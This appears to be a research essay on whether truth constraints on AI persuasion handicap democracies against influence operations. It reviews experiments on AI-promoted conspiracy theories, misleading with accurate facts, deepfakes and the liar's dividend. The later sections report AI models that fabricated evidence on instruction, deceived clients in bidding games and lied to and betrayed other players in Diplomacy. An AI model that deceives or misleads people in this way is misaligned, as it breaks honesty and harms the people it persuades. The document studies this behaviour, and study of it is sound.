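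Their example is Slovakia's 2023 election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which the pro-EU candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud. Šimečka lost, and much of the press treated the recording as decisive. But its effect is very hard to isolate, because Russia had long been running influence efforts in Slovakia and only 18% of voters trusted their government.

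The drawbacks of the countermeasures are easier to identify. A detection system needs data about innocent people to tell them apart from foreign agents, and it will wrongly flag some of them. Lahmann (2024), in *AI in the age of distrust*, adds that an alert pressures officials to delete something, even if the system was built only to monitor. These concerns rest on a moral claim that citizens may choose their own sources, including ones that spread falsehoods.

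Van Diggelen and colleagues reply in *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* that human defenders may be overwhelmed and that some use of AI "seems inevitable", provided humans keep meaningful control. Lahmann and colleagues themselves identify the best legal argument for acting, the precautionary principle, which lets a state respond to a potentially dangerous effect before scientists have established the size of the risk. They would still require a specific law and proportionate measures, and would permit AI-assisted intervention only after a competent authority had determined that a public crisis existed.

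Some researchers who are much more alarmed about the threat also want tight limits. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) would let defensive agents spread accurate, openly labelled messages where someone has verified manipulation, but calls this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure".

Evidence that influence operations cause harm is thin, which weakens arguments on both sides. If these operations rarely change minds, a democracy gives up little by not running deceptive ones. But its own lies might then also do less damage to public trust than Brandt fears.

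### Where the two cases part

Someone who believes that a state must never deceive foreign citizens, or decide what its own citizens may read, can accept the whole handicap argument and still keep the rules. For everyone else, the disagreement turns largely on five empirical questions:

1. Does lying persuade better? The handicap case needs invented evidence to move people clearly further than the best honest argument for the same aim.
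2. Do audiences reward honesty? Murrow's doctrine requires people to know who is speaking, remember that speaker's record and discount liars more than honest strangers.
3. Do deceivers beat honest agents when they compete repeatedly? They should if nobody checks how a competitor got its results, and may not if partners can identify cheats and leave them.
4. Does slowness matter more than honesty? If the truth about Talarico lost ground mainly because no rebuttal existed on the first day, faster checking would have helped more than permission to lie.
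5. Does the historical record favour restraint? USIA alone offers material to both sides, since it preached truthfulness and ran covert programmes at the same time.

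## Whether permission to lie makes an AI more persuasive

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, on whether lying makes an AI more persuasive. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants rated their belief again. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

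The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. The third also used the standard model, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system with web access checked the models' claims, and the researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

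| Model and rule | Participants | Points towards the theory when promoting it | Points away from the theory when debunking it | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, lying allowed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, lying allowed | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

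When the models were free to lie, they moved belief about equally far whether they argued for or against a theory, and the small differences could easily be chance. Nearly all the theories were false (the fact-checking system classed 91% as false and 2% as true), so the debunking model was usually right, but this gave it no advantage on average. Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

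OpenAI's own safeguards made almost no difference. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards.

The paper reports conflicting results on which AI people liked better. In the first two experiments, participants rated the promoting AI higher for new information and for the quality of its arguments, and found it less adversarial. The paper's discussion presents this as a general finding. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, keeping only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the debunking AI had the higher combined rating, by 0.23 standard deviations. The first two experiments supply roughly half of those conversations, so the last two would have to favour the debunking AI strongly to produce that result, and the paper does not mention such a reversal. One of the results may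 have the wrong sign. These ratings therefore cannot settle whether lying makes people like an AI less.

### What the truth constraint cost each side

For standard GPT-4o, subtracting each effect with the rule from the effect without it gives the cost of the rule:

- *cost to the side arguing against the theory = 12.9 − 11.0 = 1.9 points*
- *cost to the side arguing for the theory = 11.9 − 4.6 = 7.3 points*

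The published margins of error imply that the truthful side's loss under the rule could be anywhere between about −1 and 5 points, so the rule may not have hurt that side at all. It clearly hurt the side promoting falsehoods, whose loss could be between about 5 and 10 points.

Both figures compare groups that the researchers recruited separately, instead of assigning people at random to a model with or without the rule. Participants averaged 48 years old in the third experiment and 59 in the second. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory.

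If only the truthful side keeps the rule, it trails by 0.9 points, 11.0 to 11.9. Against the model without safeguards, which is closer to what a hostile intelligence service would use, it trails by 2.6 points. Neither gap is clearly different from zero. If both sides kept the rule, the truthful side would lead by 6.4 points. A government in this position would therefore gain much more from constraining its opponent's model than from freeing its own, but it has little control over a model the opponent runs on its own machines.

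Refusals explain part of the 7.3-point drop. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of its earlier effect. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the drop and refusals for the other 3.0. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to refusals, which seems to overstate their share.

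A propagandist can avoid refusals by choosing a more compliant model, so it matters whether the gap persists without them. When the researchers excluded conversations affected by refusals, truthful promotion was still 3.1 points weaker than truthful debunking, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

### Which models refused to promote conspiracies

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint came from their developers.

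| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when promoting | Change in belief when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, and openly declined in another 15.6%. Anyone who used it to spread conspiracy theories would mostly have spread arguments against them. The other three models mostly complied. Claude did so even though Anthropic's published rules for it include not deceiving the people it talks to.

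Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini or Grok, yet it moved people's beliefs furthest towards the theories. This can't show that lying less helps, because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways. But if promotion worked because of false claims, the opposite order would be more likely. Gemini was also the only one of the three that moved people further when debunking (25.3 points) than when promoting (16.1 points). Claude and Grok moved people slightly further when promoting.

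### Misleading people with accurate statements

The 4.6-point effect that remained under the truth constraint shows that a model can promote a false theory with mostly accurate claims. A model arguing that aircraft spread mind-altering chemicals can truthfully state that governments have seeded clouds and have run secret experiments on their own citizens. Both facts make the theory sound more plausible without being evidence for it. Misleading people with true statements in this way is called paltering. It was common even when the model was free to lie, as most of the promoting models' claims in the first two experiments were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

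Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) compared fabrication with the selective use of facts in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They had language models write news-style articles that were positive or negative about their subject. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream media reports, others exaggerated, and others contained fabrications. The fabrications changed readers' feelings and opinions a great deal, but no more than the selected facts did.

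Permission to lie may therefore be worth very little to someone who only wants to slant coverage of a subject. It matters more for conspiracy theories, where the truth constraint cut the promoting model's effect by about a third even when the model complied. This is probably because almost any politician or policy has some real failures that a hostile writer can select, whereas accurate evidence that the Moon landings were a hoax is hard to find.

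Selecting facts is only one way to mislead with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of AI text that misleads while staying factual, draws on psychological research showing that people's judgments also shift with the order of arguments, the precision of numbers, and the choice between equivalent descriptions. A fact-checker who examines such a text one sentence at a time will find no false statements. Jones and Bergen warned in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) that deception would be harder to detect and counter if models achieved it by arranging true facts.

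How much a defender loses therefore depends on whether its rule also forbids paltering. Anthropic's rule does, but Murrow's did not in practice. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use accurate arguments and be logically accurate, but the model evidently still misled people while following that instruction. A ban on paltering would hinder a government that wants to present its own record in the best light much more than a debunker that has the facts on its side and so has little need to palter. None of these experiments measured how much such a government would lose.

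### Why more persuasive models made more false claims

The largest study of AI persuasion seems at first to show that lying pays. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

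- Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked best of eight strategies. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points, with a plain instruction to be persuasive, to 10.6. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- That version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.
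- For some open-weight models, the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasion effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary fact-heavy instruction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .157).

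These results are compatible if people respond to the number of claims and cannot tell which are false. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Pushing a model to make more claims also leads it into subjects where it is less accurate, so more of its claims are wrong. Suppose one model makes 10 claims, of which 8 are accurate, and another makes 25, of which 16 are accurate. The second model makes more false claims (9 instead of 2) but also twice as many accurate ones. At 0.3 points per claim, its 15 extra claims would make it about 4.5 points more persuasive, whether they are true or false. Telling the first model to replace 3 of its accurate claims with invented ones would leave it with 10 claims and no gain.

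Consistent with this explanation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive once they took the total number of claims into account. If the explanation is right, the cost of a truth constraint depends on how well the model can fill the gaps:

*cost ≈ 0.3 × (false claims removed − accurate claims added in their place)*

When told to use facts, GPT-4o from March 2025 made about 25 claims per conversation, of which 9 to 10 were inaccurate. At 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, removing the inaccurate ones without replacing them would make the model nearly 3 points less persuasive. A model that could look up as many accurate facts to replace them would be just as persuasive. The 0.3 figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers randomly assigned strategies, not individual claims, and a strategy can also change other things about a conversation.

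The fabrication test is also limited, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error for its effect on persuasion runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so the instruction almost certainly did not help much. A model that lied as freely as Grok or Gemini did in Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment might get a different result.

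The number of claims also cannot fully explain why promotion became less persuasive under the truth constraint. GPT-4o made an average of 12.6 checkable claims about the theory without the rule and 12.0 with it, counting promotion and debunking together. Even if the whole reduction came from promotion, that is only about one fewer claim per conversation, worth perhaps 0.4 points. Yet promotion's effect fell by over 4 points when GPT-4o complied. The quality of claims must matter as well, because an invented eyewitness or laboratory result supports a conspiracy theory directly, while the true facts that replace it are mostly suggestive.

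The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of relevant information, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. An honest government can use this strategy too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models using the same approach were more persuasive than human experts. Rules that slow a model down or shorten its replies could therefore reduce its persuasiveness more than a ban on lying would.

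### Whether truth has an edge of its own

Questions with a known answer allow a cleaner comparison between truth and falsehood. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one.

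Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer reflects what people already knew, since those working alone got 70.2% right.

Changes in accuracy are a fairer measure. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy to 82.4%, roughly doubling the odds of a correct answer from 2.4:1 to 4.7:1. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy to 55.1%, roughly halving the odds to 1.2:1. The human persuaders' effects were smaller but similarly balanced. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, deception had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, while truthful persuasion raised it by 8.3.

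The 88.6% and the 82.4% should match, because when there are only two answers, following a truthful persuader is the same as answering correctly. If the higher figure is right, truthful persuaders did have an advantage with Claude.

Claude's deceptions also became less effective as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its truthful arguments stayed effective. The quiz takers seem to have learned from its track record.

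How confident people are in their views at the start may also matter. Costello and colleagues excluded everyone with a firm opinion, which may be one reason they found no advantage for truth on average. If so, their results apply to undecided people, and a liar would find it harder to persuade people who already know the facts.

Other experiments have found that truth does have an edge. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 people. In two, the messages were meant to persuade others of a claim, and in the other two they were meant to attract attention. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each pair, and GPT-3.5 wrote them in the other (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). Some messages had to rely on information the writer believed was true, some on information the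 writer believed was false, and the rest had no such rule. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive and were more willing to share them. The false ones often made readers believe the claim less.

This does not show that liars are at a disadvantage, because a real propagandist can also tell the truth. The messages written without any rule are a better model of an unconstrained side. Readers rated the persuasive messages that people wrote this way as nearly as truthful as those written under the truth rule. The writers barely used their freedom to lie, which suggests that losing it would have hindered them little. When writers did bend the truth to attract attention, their messages got no extra engagement or sharing. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Fay and colleagues did not examine repetition or source credibility, both of which matter to a real campaign.

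Honest speakers may also overestimate how often people will believe the truth. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded one video about a real news event and one about an invented event, and earned $10 for a video if a viewer believed it. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia point out that people who make this mistake may put too little effort into making the truth credible. A ministry that expects to be believed because it is telling the truth could do the same, for example by publishing a correction without the supporting documents.

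### When people hear both sides

Most of these participants heard only one side of the argument, whereas people in an information contest may hear both. The closest any of the experiments came to this was the correction that followed promotion in Costello and colleagues' study. Participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation and the first model's secret instructions, then rebutted the first model's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before participants had talked to either AI. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

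A permitted lie can therefore backfire if a good correction arrives quickly, but a government rarely has such favourable conditions. Like the East German ministry answering the forged letters, it seldom knows who has seen the lie or can reach them within minutes, and it has no confession from the other side. Delay matters because some of the effect lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The correction also came last in these experiments, whereas an active opponent can reply. No participant watched an honest AI and a lying one answer each other.

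Participants' willingness to share posts favoured the truthful side more clearly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Gemini's effect was smaller.

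The gap persisted among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about posting something that might be false. They conclude that debunking could have an advantage where bots for both sides compete, even if each side's bots are equally good at changing minds in private.

That conclusion depends on ordinary people doing the sharing. An influence operation with hundreds of covert personas can post its own material and does not need its converts to risk their reputations. The posts in the experiment were also imaginary, to avoid spreading conspiracy theories, although earlier research has found that what people say they would share is a fair guide to what they do share.

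Both sides would also find it hard to get people into a long conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who spent nine minutes on average discussing politics with an AI. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, which is closer to what people see in a social media feed, moved opinion by 6.1 points, about 3 points less than a conversation did.

### When the facts favour the opponent

A truth constraint makes a government only slightly less persuasive when the facts are on its side, but the loss can be larger when they aren't. Suppose a rival circulates genuine footage of an air strike that killed civilians, and the ministry responsible wants to convince the public that the strike never happened. If the figures for conspiracy theories carried over, the ministry would lose 7.3 points by following the rule, instead of the 1.9 it would lose with the facts on its side, and its rival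 would have the truth advantage. A model that followed the rule strictly would refuse to issue the denial. The ministry could still use it to explain what went wrong, announce an investigation or describe what it was doing for the victims' families.

The rule's average effect on persuasion therefore depends on how often a government wants people to believe something false. If one campaign in five had that aim, the rule would reduce persuasion by about 3 points per campaign on average (0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 7.3). Most campaigns probably concern opinions with accurate arguments on both sides, such as whether to support an alliance or a trade deal. The political issues Hackenburg and colleagues studied resemble these more closely than conspiracy theories do, and on those issues the reduction depends mainly on how many relevant facts the model can find.

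## Whether audiences reward a record of honesty

In most of the persuasion experiments, people talked once to an AI they had never used before, so they had no record to judge it by. Results from the conspiracy experiments also conflicted on whether people liked the honest AI better. A ministry or a broadcaster, by contrast, addresses the same public for years. If that public trusts it more for having been honest, the added trust could offset any persuasive power it loses by having to be truthful.

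### How trust changes the force of a claim

A simple model shows what a reputation can add. Suppose a claim would help the speaker and has an even chance of being true. An honest speaker makes it only if it is true, while a liar makes it either way. The audience cannot tell which kind of speaker it is hearing, but assigns probability *h* to the speaker being honest.

If the claim is true, both kinds of speaker make it. If it is false, only a liar does. The audience therefore hears a true claim with probability 1/2 and a false one with probability (1 − *h*)/2, which gives:

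*belief after hearing the claim = (1/2) ÷ (1 − h/2) = 1/(2 − h)*

When *h* is 0.9, belief rises from 0.50 to 0.91, and when *h* is 0.5, it rises to 0.67. When *h* is 0, belief stays at 0.50, even if the known liar happens to be telling the truth. A speaker is therefore more persuasive when the audience knows it is constrained to tell the truth, and a liar who passes for honest gains the same advantage.

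The next table compares an audience that can tell the two speakers apart with one that cannot. When an honest speaker stays silent, belief in the claim falls to 0, because a liar would have made it.

| Speaker | Belief if the audience can tell them apart | Belief if it cannot (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, claim true | 100 | 67 |
| Honest, claim false, so stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, average | 50 | 33 |
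| Liar, claim true or false | 50 | 67 |

When the audience can tell an honest speaker from a liar, the honest speaker does no worse on average, and does twice as well when the facts are on its side. When the audience can't tell them apart, the liar does twice as well on average. Real audiences may not notice when a speaker stays silent. If their belief then stays at 50, the honest speaker averages 75 and the liar 50 when the audience can tell them apart, compared with 58 and 67 when it can't, so which speaker does better still depends on whether people can recognise an honest one.

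The model also implies that trust is easier to lose than to gain. If a check confirms a claim, the audience's trust only returns to its level before the claim, because a liar would have made the same claim. If a check refutes it, trust drops to zero. An honest speaker can stand out only by passing up a useful falsehood, for example by admitting a failure that a liar would have denied, though real liars can imitate this by conceding small things.

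### What a good record did for an AI adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

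The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and student participants. The table gives the share who adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | The participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | The participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
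| 3 (420 people) | The participant was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | The participant was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The figures for the third experiment come from the 203 participants who had conversations. The others saw only a one-line hint.

People who learned the correct answers trusted the accurate AI much more. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In the second experiment, participants noticed that the always-wrong AI made more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both equally readily.

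In the third experiment, the AI's fifth answer was always wrong. A good record therefore helped it talk 67% of these people out of a correct belief they had held with about 95% confidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often honesty beats lies. A government could likewise tell the truth for years and then use that trust to get one large lie believed. Its record protects the public only if it fears losing that trust afterwards.

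People also underused the evidence they had. If an adviser has been wrong on four out of four two-choice questions, the answer it rejects is probably right. Yet 61% of the unsure participants adopted the adviser's answer, when only about 40% would have switched by chance.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults and compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. Everyone who received advice learned the correct answers. On the first question, before either adviser had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the humans persuaded 50%. By the fifth question, an AI that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, and one that had been right half the time succeeded 55% of the time.

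That roughly fits the model's prediction that people mostly lose trust rather than gain it. However, an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the AI argued for the truth found a rise from 74% to 90%. An honest government's chatbot may therefore gain little over a hostile one until someone exposes the hostile one. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a perfect record (51%, against 45% for those who had been right half the time), perhaps because they often explained correct answers badly.

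Telling the truth helped an AI persuade people only when they were already confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that arguing for the correct answer raised an AI's success rate by about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, and by about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had the right answer and refused to give it up. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor sign of being right. With the one-line hints, truth gave no advantage.

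Participants also could not tell deceit from error. After four wrong answers, they rated the explanation that the AI was mistaken 5.7 out of 7, and the explanation that it had instructions to mislead them 5.9. A propagandist whose false claim is exposed may be able to pass it off as a mistake, and would probably lose less trust that way.

These were quiz questions with nothing at stake, and participants got an immediate verdict from a source they had no reason to doubt. People who follow a war rarely get such a verdict, and each side may reject the fact-checkers the other trusts.

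### Which contests reward honesty

Honesty earns trust only if people can recognise the source when they meet it again and they find out whether its earlier claims were true, and few information contests meet both conditions.

| Contest | Can people recognise the source? | Do they learn who was right? |
|---|---|---|
| A government's evacuation warnings, issued under its own name | Yes | Often within hours |
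| A ministry chatbot that people regularly ask about public services | Yes | Often, when they use the service |
| Official casualty figures from a closed war zone | Yes | Late, if ever |
| Claims about an opponent's secret motives | Yes | Almost never |
| Burner accounts like the one in the Bondi Junction case | No | Often, but the owner can open a new account |
| One reply from a stranger in a comment thread | No | Rarely |

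The first two meet both conditions, and a defender has good reason to keep a strict truth constraint there. In an anonymous comment thread, nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a liar. Labels and signatures could help people recognise a source, but they cannot show whether its claims are true.

People may judge even a recognisable source by its allegiance instead of its accuracy. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied reactions to a fake recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, apparently ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted it on X in March 2024. Most people distrusted the recording, but mainly because it conflicted with their politics. Their reactions were coded as 37% distrust of the source and 15.1% support for al-Burhan. Some attacked Gould for being Jewish. People who rejected the recording for these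 reasons were right that it was fake, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one.

Party loyalty had a similar effect in the United States. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 people in 2020, in which participants were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. A record of honesty therefore probably matters most to people who have not chosen a side. A government may still value these people's trust, since committed opponents were unlikely to believe it anyway.

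### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Widespread lying can also hurt honest speakers by making people doubt genuine evidence. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a wrongdoer gains from this doubt by dismissing a real recording as a fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the idea into a calculation:

*liar's dividend = 1 − the probability people give to the recording being genuine*

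If viewers think that one in ten incriminating recordings is fake, they start by giving a politician's denial a 10% chance of being true. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. A viewer who applied that figure to every recording would give the denial a 50% chance. A wrongdoer benefits even if few people believe a fake, because doubt alone gives people an excuse to disregard real evidence.

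How much support a politician gains from a denial depends on the evidence and on what other response the denial is compared with. In five experiments between 2021 and 2022, researchers showed more than 15,000 American adults a real report of a politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks, usually followed by an invented response from the politician. When the report was in text, falsely calling it misinformation won the politician about 0.2 standard deviations more support than saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants saw the remarks on video, the false claim usually won no extra support, although blaming political opponents did raise support in one experiment, just after the 2022 midterms.

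A truth constraint rules out this false claim but still permits silence or an apology. The false claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology. By these figures, a politician who followed the rule when facing a true written report would lose between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations of support. A plain denial that did not mention fake news worked about as well as the claim of misinformation, so the gain may come more from ordinary lying than from public worry about fakes. In one test, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed this small gain.

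Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, re-examined the weak result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and told them of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology.

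The German result is much larger than the American one, but they measure different things. Nobody in the German experiment saw the politician stay silent, so the 1.2 points include any harm the apology did by admitting the drunkenness. Participants who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the clip, but Grohmann and colleagues traced only 0.20 of the 1.2 points, about a sixth, to that belief. The participants also did not know the politicians and could not vote for them. The experiment shows that a false denial can make people doubt real video, but not whether lying works better than saying nothing.

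Warnings about fakes can produce the same doubt even when no one is lying. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video of an actor playing a local official who admits taking a bribe. People who saw the unaltered video without a warning rated the official 2.18 on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those who had first read a general warning that deepfakes exist rated the official 1.49. When noise covered the confession, the rating was −0.29, so the warning removed a little over a quarter of the genuine video's effect.

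A warning about one particular fake is better justified, but it does not fully undo the damage, even when people read it before they see the fake. In the same experiment, people who read that a video was a deepfake just before watching it still rated the official 0.62. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) note that some of the most common measures against misinformation also make people more sceptical in general. A defender that wants the public to believe its footage should therefore name specific fakes where it can, instead of telling people to distrust what they see.

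A record of honesty is likely to help most when outsiders cannot easily check what happened. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers war crimes trials, in which a commander might claim that the voice giving an unlawful order in a genuine video is a clone. The claim can help the defence even if the judges reject it. A government that keeps a truth constraint cannot use this tactic for its own commanders, and may have to spend time authenticating its evidence against an opponent who does.

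Honest leaders need people to believe their denials too. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion, a crude deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation". If the fake had been more convincing, viewers would have had to rely more on his word. The credibility model applies here as well, because an honest leader calls a recording fake only when it is, while a liar does so regardless. If viewers start out undecided about the recording and are 90% sure that the leader is honest, a denial leaves them 91% sure that it is fake. If they instead think half of all leaders lie about such things and cannot tell which, the denial leaves them only 67% sure.

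## How honest AI agents fare against deceptive ones in games and markets

AI agents, which are models that act as well as produce text, also have to decide whom to believe. Researchers have had them compete in board games, bidding contests and simulated markets where lying can give an agent an advantage. The results bear on three claims: that deception wins a given round, that competition selects for deception, and that models whose developers describe them as aligned are honest. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another.

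In June 2025, Every's *AI Diplomacy* pitted language models against each other in the strategy game Diplomacy. Seven models each run a great power in the Europe of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Before each move, a model can send up to five private or public messages. All the models then submit their orders in secret and can break any promises they made. A unit has a strength of 1 and gains 1 for every unit that supports it, so a power often needs an ally to advance.

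Eighteen models took part. According to Every, the most successful of them "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the others, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory.

These games are suggestive, but they are not a controlled test of honesty because the models also differ in planning ability and much else. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, found that larger models play best and noted that results vary widely from match to match. A strong planner may therefore win more and lie more without the lies causing the wins. Choosing peace is also different from telling the truth, since a player could truthfully announce every attack before making it.

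### Deception in a single contest

A fair test needs players that differ only in whether they keep their word. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, built such players for Diplomacy. The agents used no language models. They all judged positions with the same trained networks and negotiated formal contracts about their next moves. Some always kept their contracts, while others assumed their partner would keep the contract and broke it if they found a better move. In 10,000 games for each mix of players, the contract-breakers won two to three times as often.

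This is strong evidence that deception can win against partners who never react to it. But the deception consisted of false promises, which nobody can check until it is too late, whereas influence operations mostly make false claims about the world.

Evidence that such claims help language models win is weaker. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. A separate GPT-4o auditor saw the profiles and counted deceptive claims.

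Explicit permission to deceive did not make the six tested models noticeably more successful. When they submitted a single proposal, they won between 0% and 12% of contests with permission and between 2% and 10% without it. These rates were low apparently because the scenarios gave the tested bidder the weaker abilities. When bidders could question each other over several turns, the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and unchanged in the seventh.

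Even without permission to deceive, the models deceived the client in 84% to 94% of single-proposal contests. The result therefore compares frequent deception with slightly more frequent deception, and does not show that honesty does as well as lying. Both bidders also seem to have had permission at the same time, which would have cancelled out any advantage.

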